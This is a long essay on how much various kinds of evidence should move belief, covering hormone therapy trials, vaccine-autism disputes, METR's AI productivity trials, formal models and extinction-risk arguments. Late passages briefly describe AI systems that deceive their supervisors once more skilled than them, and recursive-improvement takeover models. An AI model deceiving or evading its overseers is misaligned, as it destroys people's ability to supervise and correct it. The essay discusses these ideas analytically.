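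In 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered the suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, and a gene explains all of it, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. A bias that could easily produce a 20% difference in risk can't easily produce a ninefold one, so a strong association is less likely than a weak one if the causal claim is false.

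With hormone therapy, a randomised trial contradicted the observational evidence. By the 1990s many observational studies had found that women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't, often 40% or 50% less. Doctors prescribed them partly for that reason. Then the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, gave 16,608 women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped it in 2002, after about five years. Women on the hormones had 29% more heart disease, or seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women, as well as more strokes and breast cancers.

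In study after study, women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier and to see doctors more often. So doctors who grew more confident with each study were in the fourth row of the table, though they thought they were in the third. They should also have been wary of the size of the effect, since a healthier group of women could easily have half the risk without any drug.

However, the women in the trial were 63 on average, and most women start hormones much younger. When Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the main observational studies in 2008, they counted women from the day they started treatment, as a trial does, and most of its disagreement with the trial went away. They attributed the rest largely to differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove the broad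 warnings it had put on these products after the trial. According to *HHS Public Health Policy Actions Under the Trump Administration 2025-2026* (2025), by the health policy organisation KFF, the new labels would describe long-term benefits for women who start within ten years of menopause. The trial had too few of these women to settle whether they get those benefits.

People tired of demands for trials like to mention parachutes. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a spoof review in the *British Medical Journal* that searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran a trial in which 23 people, randomly given a parachute or an empty backpack, jumped an average of about 60 centimetres from an aircraft parked on the ground. The parachutes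 made no difference to deaths or injuries.

The first joke works because almost everybody who falls from a plane without a parachute dies. No plausible confounder could explain that, so ordinary observation is very strong evidence that parachutes work. The second joke is about generalising, since the only people willing to enter the trial didn't need a parachute. But few treatments are like parachutes. The cancer doctor Vinay Prasad and three colleagues found 35 medical practices that papers had compared to parachutes. Researchers had set up trials of 22 of these practices, and only six of those had shown a clear benefit.

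### How sure to be before acting

Owen may be mixing up two questions, how confident he should be that the limit works, and how confident a government should be before it imposes one. Suppose acting brings a benefit *B* if the claim is true and a cost *C* if it is false. Acting pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when the credence p is above:

C ÷ (C + B)

In the umbrella example, taking an umbrella saves $45 if it rains and wastes $5 if it doesn't. The threshold is 5 ÷ 50, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Reaching that threshold doesn't require a likelihood ratio as large as a trial's. If acting wrongly loses nine times what acting rightly gains, the threshold is 90%, and even a positive trial, which raises Carys's probability to 87%, isn't quite enough.

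At the end of his lecture, Hill said one might restrict a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, because little harm would follow from being wrong. One would want fair evidence before replacing a factory oil that may cause cancer, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they like.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes an argument of this form about a much larger risk. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says the figure isn't precise, and argues for pausing development now because the main disagreements won't be resolved in time. Someone who thought a pause would reliably prevent the disaster and cause only a hundredth of the losses should favour one if they put the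 chance of disaster above 1%. Most of the argument should then be about the losses from a pause and whether it would work. Anyone can abuse the formula by imagining a disaster large enough to make the threshold tiny, so people need evidence for the benefit of acting as well as for the claim.

A government can also act without trial-level certainty and still run a trial. If it is 40% sure that a policy will work, it can introduce the policy in some places first and choose those places by lot.

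### Prasad and his critics

Prasad is one of the most vocal defenders of randomised trials. In Sensible Medicine's *In Defense of the Randomized Trial*, he points out that the Romans could have randomised people to lead or other pipes and checked their mental health ten years later. He thinks they didn't because people prefer stories to randomness, and that many experts still resist trials for the same reason. His main argument is that "only randomization solves all the problems at once". The problems he means are confounding, the selection of unusual patients, and what he calls time zero, the question of when to start counting.

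The problem of when to start counting is less obvious than confounding. Some observational studies found that statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against cancer. They classed people as long-term users by how long they kept taking the drug. But people have to live for ten years to take statins for ten years, and the studies left out those who got cancer early, so the long-term users were bound to look healthy. Finke describes how Barbra Dickerman and colleagues re-examined the question using the records of 733,804 people. They wrote down the trial they would have liked to run, with a clear starting date, and analysed the records as if they had come from it. The protective effect disappeared. This method, *target trial emulation*, fixes the starting date without randomisation, but it deals only with confounders that somebody has recorded. Prasad is right that randomisation handles both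 problems together.

He also has good examples of treatments that made sense and failed. Doctors used to give flecainide to people who had had a heart attack, because it suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a trial, more than twice as many patients died on flecainide and a similar drug as on placebo. He is also right that people say "we can't randomise that" too easily. Masks are one of his examples, and researchers ran a mask trial in Bangladesh in 2020 and 2021, with about 340,000 adults in some 600 villages.

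But he often writes as if having no trial meant having no credible data, which is true only if all other evidence has a ratio near 1. He mentions smoking and parachutes in one sentence, saying that he and his colleagues have dealt with them elsewhere. Their count of practices that have been compared to parachutes is good evidence that doctors overrate untested treatments, but it doesn't show that observational evidence is worthless when an effect is large.

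A reader replied under Prasad's article that he should run one of the trials himself. Howard (2026) makes the same complaint in the title *Dr. Vinay Prasad Created Long Lists of Randomized Trials*, which adds that the trials were "for Other People to Do". The complaint bears on how likely Prasad is to have to change his mind, though not on whether the trials are needed. Someone who asks only for studies that nobody is going to run can expect to keep his view.

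The more serious criticism is that Prasad has been inconsistent. According to the blog Science-Based Medicine, he said in 2023 that it was false to argue that trials are sometimes impossible, impractical or not useful, and summed up his philosophy as "RCT or STFU", meaning run a trial or be quiet. He became a senior FDA official in 2025, and the blog quotes him as saying in that role that trials "are not always feasible, possible, or practical", and that the government didn't need them to take petroleum dyes out of food. He has since left the agency, which he discussed in Reason's *Vinay Prasad* (2026).

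His later view is better, and the threshold formula supports what he said about dyes. If removing a dye costs little, weak evidence of harm is enough. But the same formula applies to masks and vaccines. Someone who uses it for the policies he likes, and asks for trials of the policies he dislikes, is judging methods by their results, as the students did with the studies of capital punishment.

### Vaccines and autism

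The question "What would change your mind?" came up on 30 January 2025, when the Senate HELP Committee questioned Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had long campaigned against vaccines and was President Trump's nominee for health secretary. Bill Cassidy, the committee's chairman and a doctor, asked in his opening statement, "Can data and information change your opinion"? He then asked whether Kennedy would reassure mothers that the measles and hepatitis B vaccines don't cause autism (*Nomination of Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*, 2025).

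"If the data is there I will absolutely do that," Kennedy said. Cassidy asked whether he would accept the existing studies or say he needed more. Kennedy said he would accept them and would apologise for any statements that had misled people.

Later in the hearing Cassidy looked up a 2014 *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of others. It covered five cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. They included about 1.2 million children, and the meta-analysis found no link between vaccines and autism. Kennedy offered to meet Cassidy to discuss it. He said there were other studies, and named one by a researcher called Mawson that "shows the opposite". That study used Florida's Medicaid records for 47,000 nine-year-olds. Michigan Public (2025) reported that when senators showed Kennedy data during the hearing, he said he wasn't familiar with it or gave reasons to doubt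 it.

Kennedy didn't ask for a randomised trial of vaccines and autism. The study he relied on was observational, and he asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for more observational studies, along with animal and laboratory work. So he couldn't use the lack of randomisation as grounds for dismissing the studies of 1.2 million children. He needed a reason to think that bias was hiding an effect in those studies but wasn't creating one in the Florida study. Bias could create an apparent effect in medical records because children who see doctors often are more likely both to have their vaccinations recorded and to get a diagnosis.

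Bias can also hide an effect. Parents who notice early signs of autism, or who already have an autistic child, might put off vaccinating, which would make the vaccinated children look healthier. Anders Hviid and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study that followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) were 0.93 times as likely to be diagnosed with autism as those who hadn't, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02. They also found no increase among children with autistic siblings.

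A randomised trial could hardly improve on the Danish data, which already make a rise of even a tenth in autism diagnoses very unlikely. If 3% of children are diagnosed with autism, a trial would need about 53,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.3%, and the unvaccinated group would go without protection from measles for years.

Kennedy told Cassidy that the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, was the "ultimate arbiter of safety". The institute had already concluded, in 2004 and again in 2011, that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism. In 2011 it also found too little evidence to judge whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough was linked to autism, so Kennedy could fairly have said that the evidence against a link was weaker for some vaccines than for others. But he never said how much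 data would be enough, and setting a condition that vague can be a way of refusing to change one's mind.

Within three months of the Senate confirming Robert F. Kennedy Jr., his department announced that all new vaccines would go through placebo-controlled trials before approval, which it called "a radical departure from past practices" (BBC, *RFK Jr plans placebo-trial testing for 'all new vaccines'*). Offit and other specialists disputed that description in MPR News' *RFK Jr. to require placebo-controlled studies for new vaccines* (2025), because companies already routinely test new vaccines against placebos. Al-Faruque (2025) explained in *This Week at FDA* that the change would affect new vaccines for diseases that already have an approved one. Researchers usually compare these with the existing vaccine, because a placebo would leave people exposed to a preventable disease.

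This policy was about licensing, so it would not have settled anything about autism, but it does put Owen's rule into practice. KFF records that in May 2025 the FDA began to require randomised trials of new COVID vaccines for people at ordinary risk. It had previously accepted evidence of immune response. In November, an internal email proposed trials measuring actual illness for most new vaccines. The following February, the FDA's leaders cut the usual requirement for approving a drug from two trials to one.

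KFF also describes reports that in spring 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, who was overseeing the CDC, held back an agency study finding that COVID vaccination had cut hospital admissions by 55%. He objected to the study's design, which researchers had used in dozens of published studies. The study came out in another journal in June. His objection may have been sincere, but it would have been more convincing if he had made it before anyone knew the result.

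In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, an article by fact-checkers, calls the new page misleading. The same could be said of any possible harm, because no study, randomised or not, can make us completely certain that a harm doesn't exist. Studies can show that an effect is either absent or very small, as the Danish study did.

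Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that by August 2026 Kennedy had missed his own deadline for finding what causes autism and had produced no evidence against vaccines. Trump publicly blamed vaccines anyway. His order of 10 August, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), doesn't mention autism and still recommends measles vaccination for all children. It also says children should have separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once these are available, but cites no trial showing that they are safer. The Association of Health Care Journalists pointed out that the order can't legally change the vaccination schedule.

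Kennedy's position has hardly moved. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), by Defend Public Health, which campaigns against his policies, reports that in September he praised Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper started the MMR scare and was later retracted. In October, Offit writes, Kennedy's department announced that it would pay doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries and search medical records for more. Both methods are observational, and paying doctors for reports creates an obvious bias.

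### A trial that stopped working

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, faced a different difficulty when people no longer wanted to be in the control group. In early 2025 it studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The result surprised many people and gave those who believed AI made programmers faster a good reason to be less sure.

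METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial didn't give a reliable answer. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part.

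Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. AI makes no difference to eight of them, but it would cut the other two from twenty hours to two. The programmer submits only the eight to METR's trial and does the other two with AI outside it. METR randomises the eight, analyses them correctly, and finds no effect.

The raw results showed tasks taking 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, and both margins of error included zero. Under Owen's rule, this trial is the best evidence available because it is randomised. METR's researchers called it very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. They also thought, partly from talking to the programmers, that AI was probably making them faster than it had a year earlier. They could say the true effect was likely larger than their estimate because they knew which tasks were missing. Their plans include shorter, better-paid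 trials, as well as surveys and observational data on how programmers use AI.

Other researchers have similar problems. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists described their studies of how much AI helps people with tasks, and nearly all the studies were randomised. Companies update the AI model during a study, and people in the control group can easily get access to AI. One specialist complained that trials measure how well people use AI today. Even a perfect trial would not show how well they will use it after a few years of practice, which the specialist said is what people worried about safety want to know.

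### Rules for institutions and rules for people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, takes up the same trial in *Science and speculation* (2026). She compares science to a court. A court throws out hearsay, even when it would reasonably make a juror more suspicious, and science likewise has strict rules about what counts as evidence. Science therefore reaches the truth later than a careful individual could. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists didn't agree about it until some eighty years later.

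She still defends the strictness. People will never agree on their starting credences, so they need a process that picks out evidence strong enough to overwhelm those differences. Scientists have biases and conflicts of interest, and it is easier to check whether they preregistered a study than whether they are honest. She disagrees with sceptics who say that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, but she has more sympathy for them than most people who share her worries do. She thinks that relaxing the rules for governments would more likely lead to "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" than to careful regulation of AI.

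But she also argues that AI may be changing too fast for the rules to work. METR's trial of early 2025 tools made news, but its design no longer worked by the time her colleagues studied the tools of late 2025. She thinks there is a serious chance that science's caution will get us killed, though she doesn't want to abandon it. Researchers can already study AI agents that lie and cheat, and scientific consensus also comes from arguments and from seeing whose predictions come true. She hopes AI will speed this up too.

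The vaccine case supports her fear about loose rules, since the August order recommended separate shots without a trial. But officials in the same government also made COVID vaccines harder to approve by using strict rules. An institution can do damage with either kind of rule if it chooses between them case by case, so it should at least decide which one applies before it sees the evidence.

In Cotra's comparison, a juror may privately think the defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit, because the evidence fell short of the court's standard of proof. Owen could likewise think that Wales should have tested the limit in towns chosen by lottery before imposing it everywhere, and vote accordingly. He could also reasonably tell his friend that the gap between Wales and England has raised his estimate from 20% to 35%.

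## When a formal model counts as evidence

Owen's friend could also try to change Owen's mind without any figures from Wales. Suppose he asks how likely the limit is to make drivers on the affected streets slow down, and Owen says 70%. He then asks how likely injuries there are to fall if drivers do slow down because of the limit, and Owen says 90%, since a slower car does less damage. Multiplying the two gives a 63% chance that the limit reduces injuries by slowing drivers. Owen can't consistently believe that and be only 20% sure that the limit reduces injuries.

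Owen has learned nothing new about roads, but he now knows that three of his opinions can't all be right. He might raise the 20%. He might instead decide that the 90% was too high, because people may pay less attention when they drive slowly. Then speed camera readings wouldn't settle much, and his friend should look for data on attention. If Owen decides that the 70% was too high, speed camera readings are what they need.

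A formal model usually has more steps than this and more exactly stated assumptions, as Elvik's formula linking speed to injuries does. But it can change a view for the same reason.

### Working out what a theory implies

Philosophers came to this question through Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity accounts for those 43 arcseconds. Physicists regarded this as some of the best evidence for the theory, even though nobody had made a new observation of Mercury.

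In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to prevent an already known observation from supporting a new theory. Before Einstein explained it, astronomers were already sure that Mercury's orbit shifted by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, so the probability of that observation was 1 whether Einstein was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the observation shouldn't change anyone's confidence in his theory.

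The philosopher Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists did learn something in 1915, which was that the theory implies the 43 arcseconds. Standard probability theory assumes that people already know every logical consequence of what they believe, which nobody does. Garber dropped that assumption and treated "the theory implies 43 arcseconds" as an ordinary claim that someone can be unsure about.

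Suppose a physicist gave the theory a 10% chance before the calculation. If the theory is true, it almost has to give the right figure for Mercury, 43 arcseconds per century. If it is false, it could have given any figure, and the physicist might put the chance of it giving 43 at one in fifty. The right figure is then about 50 times as likely if the theory is true, so learning the result should raise the physicist's probability from 10% to about 85%.

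The calculation could also have counted against the theory. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. By the same reasoning, that result should have made them less sure of the earlier version, but Einstein kept it for two more years.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for credences that change when people think or calculate, not only when they observe. One of his examples was chess. Both players can see the whole board, but a player who analyses the position for ten minutes may go from 50% to 90% sure of winning.

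A calculation can serve as a stated condition if nobody has done it yet. Carys could say, "If Elvik's formula predicts a fall of less than 2% from the speeds they're expecting, I'll go down to 20%." She has to trust the formula, but she doesn't need to wait for the police figures.

### Schelling's coins

A model can also show that something is possible when people had assumed it wasn't. The economist Thomas Schelling did this in the 1970s for segregated neighbourhoods, using a board and some coins.

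In one version, Schelling started with 60 coins on a chessboard, alternating dimes and pennies so that every part of the board was mixed, and left the corners empty. Each coin stood for a household, which was content if more than a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. He removed 20 coins at random and put 5 back at random, which left a few households discontented. He then moved each of these to the nearest empty square where it would be content.

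Each move can cause other households to move. Suppose a dime has six neighbours, two of them dimes. That is exactly a third, so the household leaves, and those two dimes each lose a neighbour of their own kind. One of them may now leave too. The pennies near the dime's new square each gain a neighbour of the other kind, and one of those may also leave. When the moves stop, the dimes and pennies are mostly in separate blocks, although every household would have been happy in a mixed area.

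Suppose someone sees a map of a city whose black and white residents live in separate districts, and wants to know whether residents are strongly prejudiced or just don't want to be badly outnumbered. They start by giving each explanation a 50% chance. Before hearing of Schelling, they might have given such a map a 90% chance if prejudice is strong and 5% if it is mild. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the map raises their probability of strong prejudice to 95%. After trying Schelling's model with coins, they might raise the 5% to 60%. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same map raises their probability of strong prejudice only to 60%.

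They can't learn from the model what residents of that city want. It does correct a mistake about how much they could learn from the map, and it gives them a reason to look at other evidence, such as surveys of residents or records of who moves out when the neighbours change. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, which had done a great deal to separate people in American cities, so the coins are not evidence that those causes were unimportant.

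### A year of arithmetic about carbon dioxide

For his 1896 estimate of warming, which Cotra discusses, Arrhenius used measurements of heat radiation from the moon that the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made for another purpose. When the moon is low in the sky, its radiation passes through more air, so Arrhenius could use Langley's readings to estimate how much of that radiation carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb.

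He then divided the earth into strips of latitude. For each strip and season, he worked out the temperature at which the ground would lose as much heat as it received, with more or less carbon dioxide in the air. He also allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, now gives a best estimate of about 3°C.

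Anyone who accepted Arrhenius's physics and Langley's readings had reason to be more confident that burning enough coal would warm the world, but they could still doubt the assumptions. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube barely changed how much heat got through. If carbon dioxide already blocked nearly all the heat it could, adding more would make little difference. Many scientists accepted this argument for decades.

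Ångström was wrong about the atmosphere. Heat escapes to space from high up, where the air is thin and contains little water vapour. Extra carbon dioxide makes the heat escape from higher still, where the air is colder and gives off less. Physicists showed this properly in the 1950s with better measurements and early computers. Arrhenius's critics had named one assumption and said why they doubted it, so others could check it.

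Arrhenius also calculated that the warming should be greater in winter than in summer, at night than by day, and far from the equator than near it. A brighter sun would tend to warm days more than nights. So even someone who rejected his estimate of 5 or 6 degrees could have used his calculation to decide which thermometer readings to collect and how to interpret them.

### What it is worth to make extinction less likely

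Some models are mainly useful for finding out what an argument depends on. Many people who worry about human extinction believe that the risk is high this century, and that reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk often doesn't make reducing it more valuable.

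He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing has any value after extinction. Someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, but can't affect later centuries. The value of the cut takes three steps:

1. If humanity gets through this century, the value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v ÷ r.
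2. Cutting the risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r.
3. The cut is therefore worth f × r × (v ÷ r), which is f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth is worth the same whether it is high or low. If r is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth 0.1v. If r is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. When the risk is high there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

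On these assumptions, reducing this century's risk is worth at most 1v, the value of one century, even if the risk is removed altogether. An action that cuts that risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

People who think the work is far more valuable than this usually believe we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk will drop. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then gives us a thousand more centuries on average instead of five, and raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is worth 20v, two hundred times as much as before.

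The table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century, for dangerous periods of different lengths.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad explains the right-hand column with a comparison. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long and happy life afterwards, you would spend nearly everything you had on surviving the weekend. If you had a 20% chance of dying every day for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you might as well enjoy yourself.

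A high risk this century makes work to reduce it more valuable only if the risk later falls. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, a given proportional cut in this century's risk is worth 20v when that risk is 20%, but only 2v when it is 2%.

When two people disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction, evidence about whether this century's risk is 2% or 20% therefore matters less than evidence that risk will soon fall by a lot and stay low. Someone who accepts the model could say that a good reason to expect a drop to 0.1% within two centuries would make them value this work at over a hundred times what they do now. Thorstad, who declines to forecast the risks himself, goes through several such reasons and finds them weak.

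One argument is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. If a country that size came to care about everybody, it would care about at most twenty times as many people as before, and he thinks that increase is much too small. Another argument is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but doubts that consumption drives most of the risk.

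He leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage such risks. He says the question is too hard to settle in one paper. This is a large omission for anyone worried mainly about AI, since they may be counting on that possibility. But they can still see from the table how much depends on it.

### Assumptions that everyone knows are false

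Nobody thinks that existential risk stays the same for ever, or that people choose their homes by the rule Schelling used to move his coins. One reader of *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that its conclusion depended mostly on the assumption of constant risk. Even a constant risk of one in ten thousand per century would leave humanity virtually no chance of lasting ten billion years.

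The reader also doubted that extinction stays equally likely as humanity grows. If people lived in ten completely isolated settlements, each with a 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in ten million. But the reader added that most of the remaining danger would come from threats that could reach every settlement. The objection leaves open how many threats could do that, which people could investigate.

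Thorstad agreed that constant risk was open to challenge, but replied that for humanity to have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk must keep falling, and fast enough. For example, if risk starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. If it instead falls from 20% to 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on (20% divided by two, three, four), humanity eventually goes extinct with probability 1. Thorstad asked the reader to write down a rival model, and said that more models are "(almost) always better". The reader had already said that it was easier to object to one parameter than to argue in the abstract.

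The economist Robert Sugden gave a more general defence in 2000, with Schelling's coins as one of his two main examples. He thought a good model describes a *credible world*, an invented place that could be real given what we know about how things work, much as the events in a realistic novel could have happened. We reason from it to actual cities as we might reason from Chicago to Detroit. The two cities differ, but if the same process might be at work in both, what happens in one is some evidence about the other.

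Sugden's account seems right about why Schelling's model persuades people, but credibility is a matter of judgment, and people find models credible partly because they like the results. The account would be more useful to a sceptic if it included a way to check whether a model is credible.

Researchers usually check a model with *robustness analysis*, changing its assumptions one at a time to see whether the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins expressed the hope behind this method in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Schelling's result has held up under many such changes. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed in 2007 that separate blocks can form even if every household likes an evenly mixed neighbourhood best.

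Thorstad did the same with the assumption that every century has equal value. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 5v when it is 2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 495v. His claim that a high risk doesn't raise the value of the work still holds, and more strongly than before. But his claim that the work has only modest value no longer holds for people who think the risk is low and value will grow fast.

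In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that people expect too much from such checks. The models that researchers compare usually share some false assumptions that nobody has replaced. Levins's lies are then not independent, and their agreement is like that of observational studies with the same bias. Every version of Schelling's model, for example, might let households move freely into any empty home. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis is good for discovering hypotheses but not for confirming them.

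Thorstad's paper supports what they say the method can do, because he learned which assumption mattered by changing it. Both of his versions with growing value kept the risk constant, and when he let the risk fall, the answer changed by a factor of up to two thousand. If a result disappears when you change one assumption, you know which assumption to investigate. If it doesn't disappear, you can be a little more confident in it, and how much depends on what you haven't changed yet.

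### Results that somebody chose

People can also build models to support a conclusion they already favour, whether or not they mean to deceive. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post by a Finnish computer scientist, mentions a local saying that a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision. When the city council considers a new railway, supporters and opponents publish different forecasts of its costs and benefits. Each side adjusts assumptions, such as how many people will switch from cars to trains, until the total supports its position.

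The post makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress that comes with forecasting models. It argues that the scenario's numbers are mostly intuitions, and that putting a guess through a model doesn't turn it into evidence.

A model's total has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so isn't evidence, if the modeller could have got either answer from equally defensible assumptions. But forecasts for a proposed railway line may still be worth having. Suppose the line would cost €10 million a year, and each regular passenger would be worth €2,000 a year in fares, saved time and cleaner air. The line breaks even at 5,000 passengers. Supporters have assumed 7,000 and opponents 3,000. Neither number is evidence, but both sides now have a reason to find out how many people use similar lines elsewhere, and each can say beforehand what count would change its vote. This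 would be harder if one side had argued about the climate and the other about waste.

This only works if everybody can see the assumptions and change them, which is easy with three inputs and hard with fifty. The post is right that ordinary citizens can't be expected to find the input that matters, but they can ask the modeller which few inputs the result depends on most.

The post uses "evidence" as evidence-based policy does, to mean good studies that other researchers have confirmed, so models rarely qualify. A commenter asked what standard an argument has to meet, and pointed out that a government without such studies still has to do something, even if it only leaves things as they are. This confuses how sure to be with when to act, as Owen may have done.

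### Four requests about AI

People in the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction ask for different kinds of evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) suggest why new data alone haven't ended the dispute. They used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared guests who were optimistic about extinction risk with guests who were pessimistic. The two groups disagreed about what causes what and about what will happen, but rarely about present facts.

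The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, thinks that catastrophic risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligent AI permanently is impossible. They agree about the current state of the technology but differ over how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. One weakness of the method is that about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated, so the language models had to infer it. But people can put forecasts and claims about causes like these into a model.

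In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific". He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. He complained that the main answer he got was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

If so, he was right to complain. His question about the danger zone is especially good, because somebody could answer it with a list of warning signs that other people could check. But he didn't say what answer would make him more worried. He thinks the idea is a category error, since AI is code that people own and control, and is no more going to come alive "than your toaster will". If it is a category error, no hypothesis could pass any test, and he has asked for something he wouldn't accept. He would need to say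 what an AI might do that a toaster couldn't, and how much that would worry him.

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he said he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had made one, and that after some twenty years of discussion there wasn't a single one.

One reader wrote a small program in which AI systems behave better at first, then rapidly worse once they become more skilled at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. The reader thought the program was too simple to be strong evidence, sent it to Cowen, and reported that he agreed.

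Perhaps Cowen was right about that program, since its output seems to have roughly repeated its author's assumptions. But he had asked for a model, and when he got one he asked for evidence. Others pointed to a model that multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps in which someone builds a powerful AI, it has the wrong aims, it does damage, and nobody can undo the damage. Somebody else guessed that an economist would call those probabilities survey results, and would want to see the incentives of the companies, the regulators and the AIs. That may well be what Cowen meant, but people had to guess. Someone set up a prediction market on whether he would accept by October 2023 that a model existed, and could only settle it by whether he said so.

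Another reader doubted that the request made sense. Ten million years ago, the reader argued, nobody could have built a mathematical model, tested against data, in which the descendants of apes threaten the descendants of giant ground sloths. The sloths were bigger and lived on another continent. The reader is probably right that no model could have covered the whole story, since it would have had to include the invention of spears.

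A model of one step is more promising, and one reader offered $300 for it. Suppose AI systems improve AI research, and each round of improvement is *k* times as big as the one before. If *k* is 0.5, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. If *k* is 1.1, the total after fifty rounds is more than a thousand times the first. Arguments about a sudden takeover often depend on *k* being above 1. Researchers can measure whether each generation of AI speeds up research more than the last one did, and anyone can say today what value of *k* would worry them.

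By 2026 Cowen was instead asking people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the stock market falls below a set level. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that most catastrophes would frighten investors well before everyone died, so the worriers could profit. Few of them buy these options, which he takes as a sign that, deep down, they don't expect things to be so bad.

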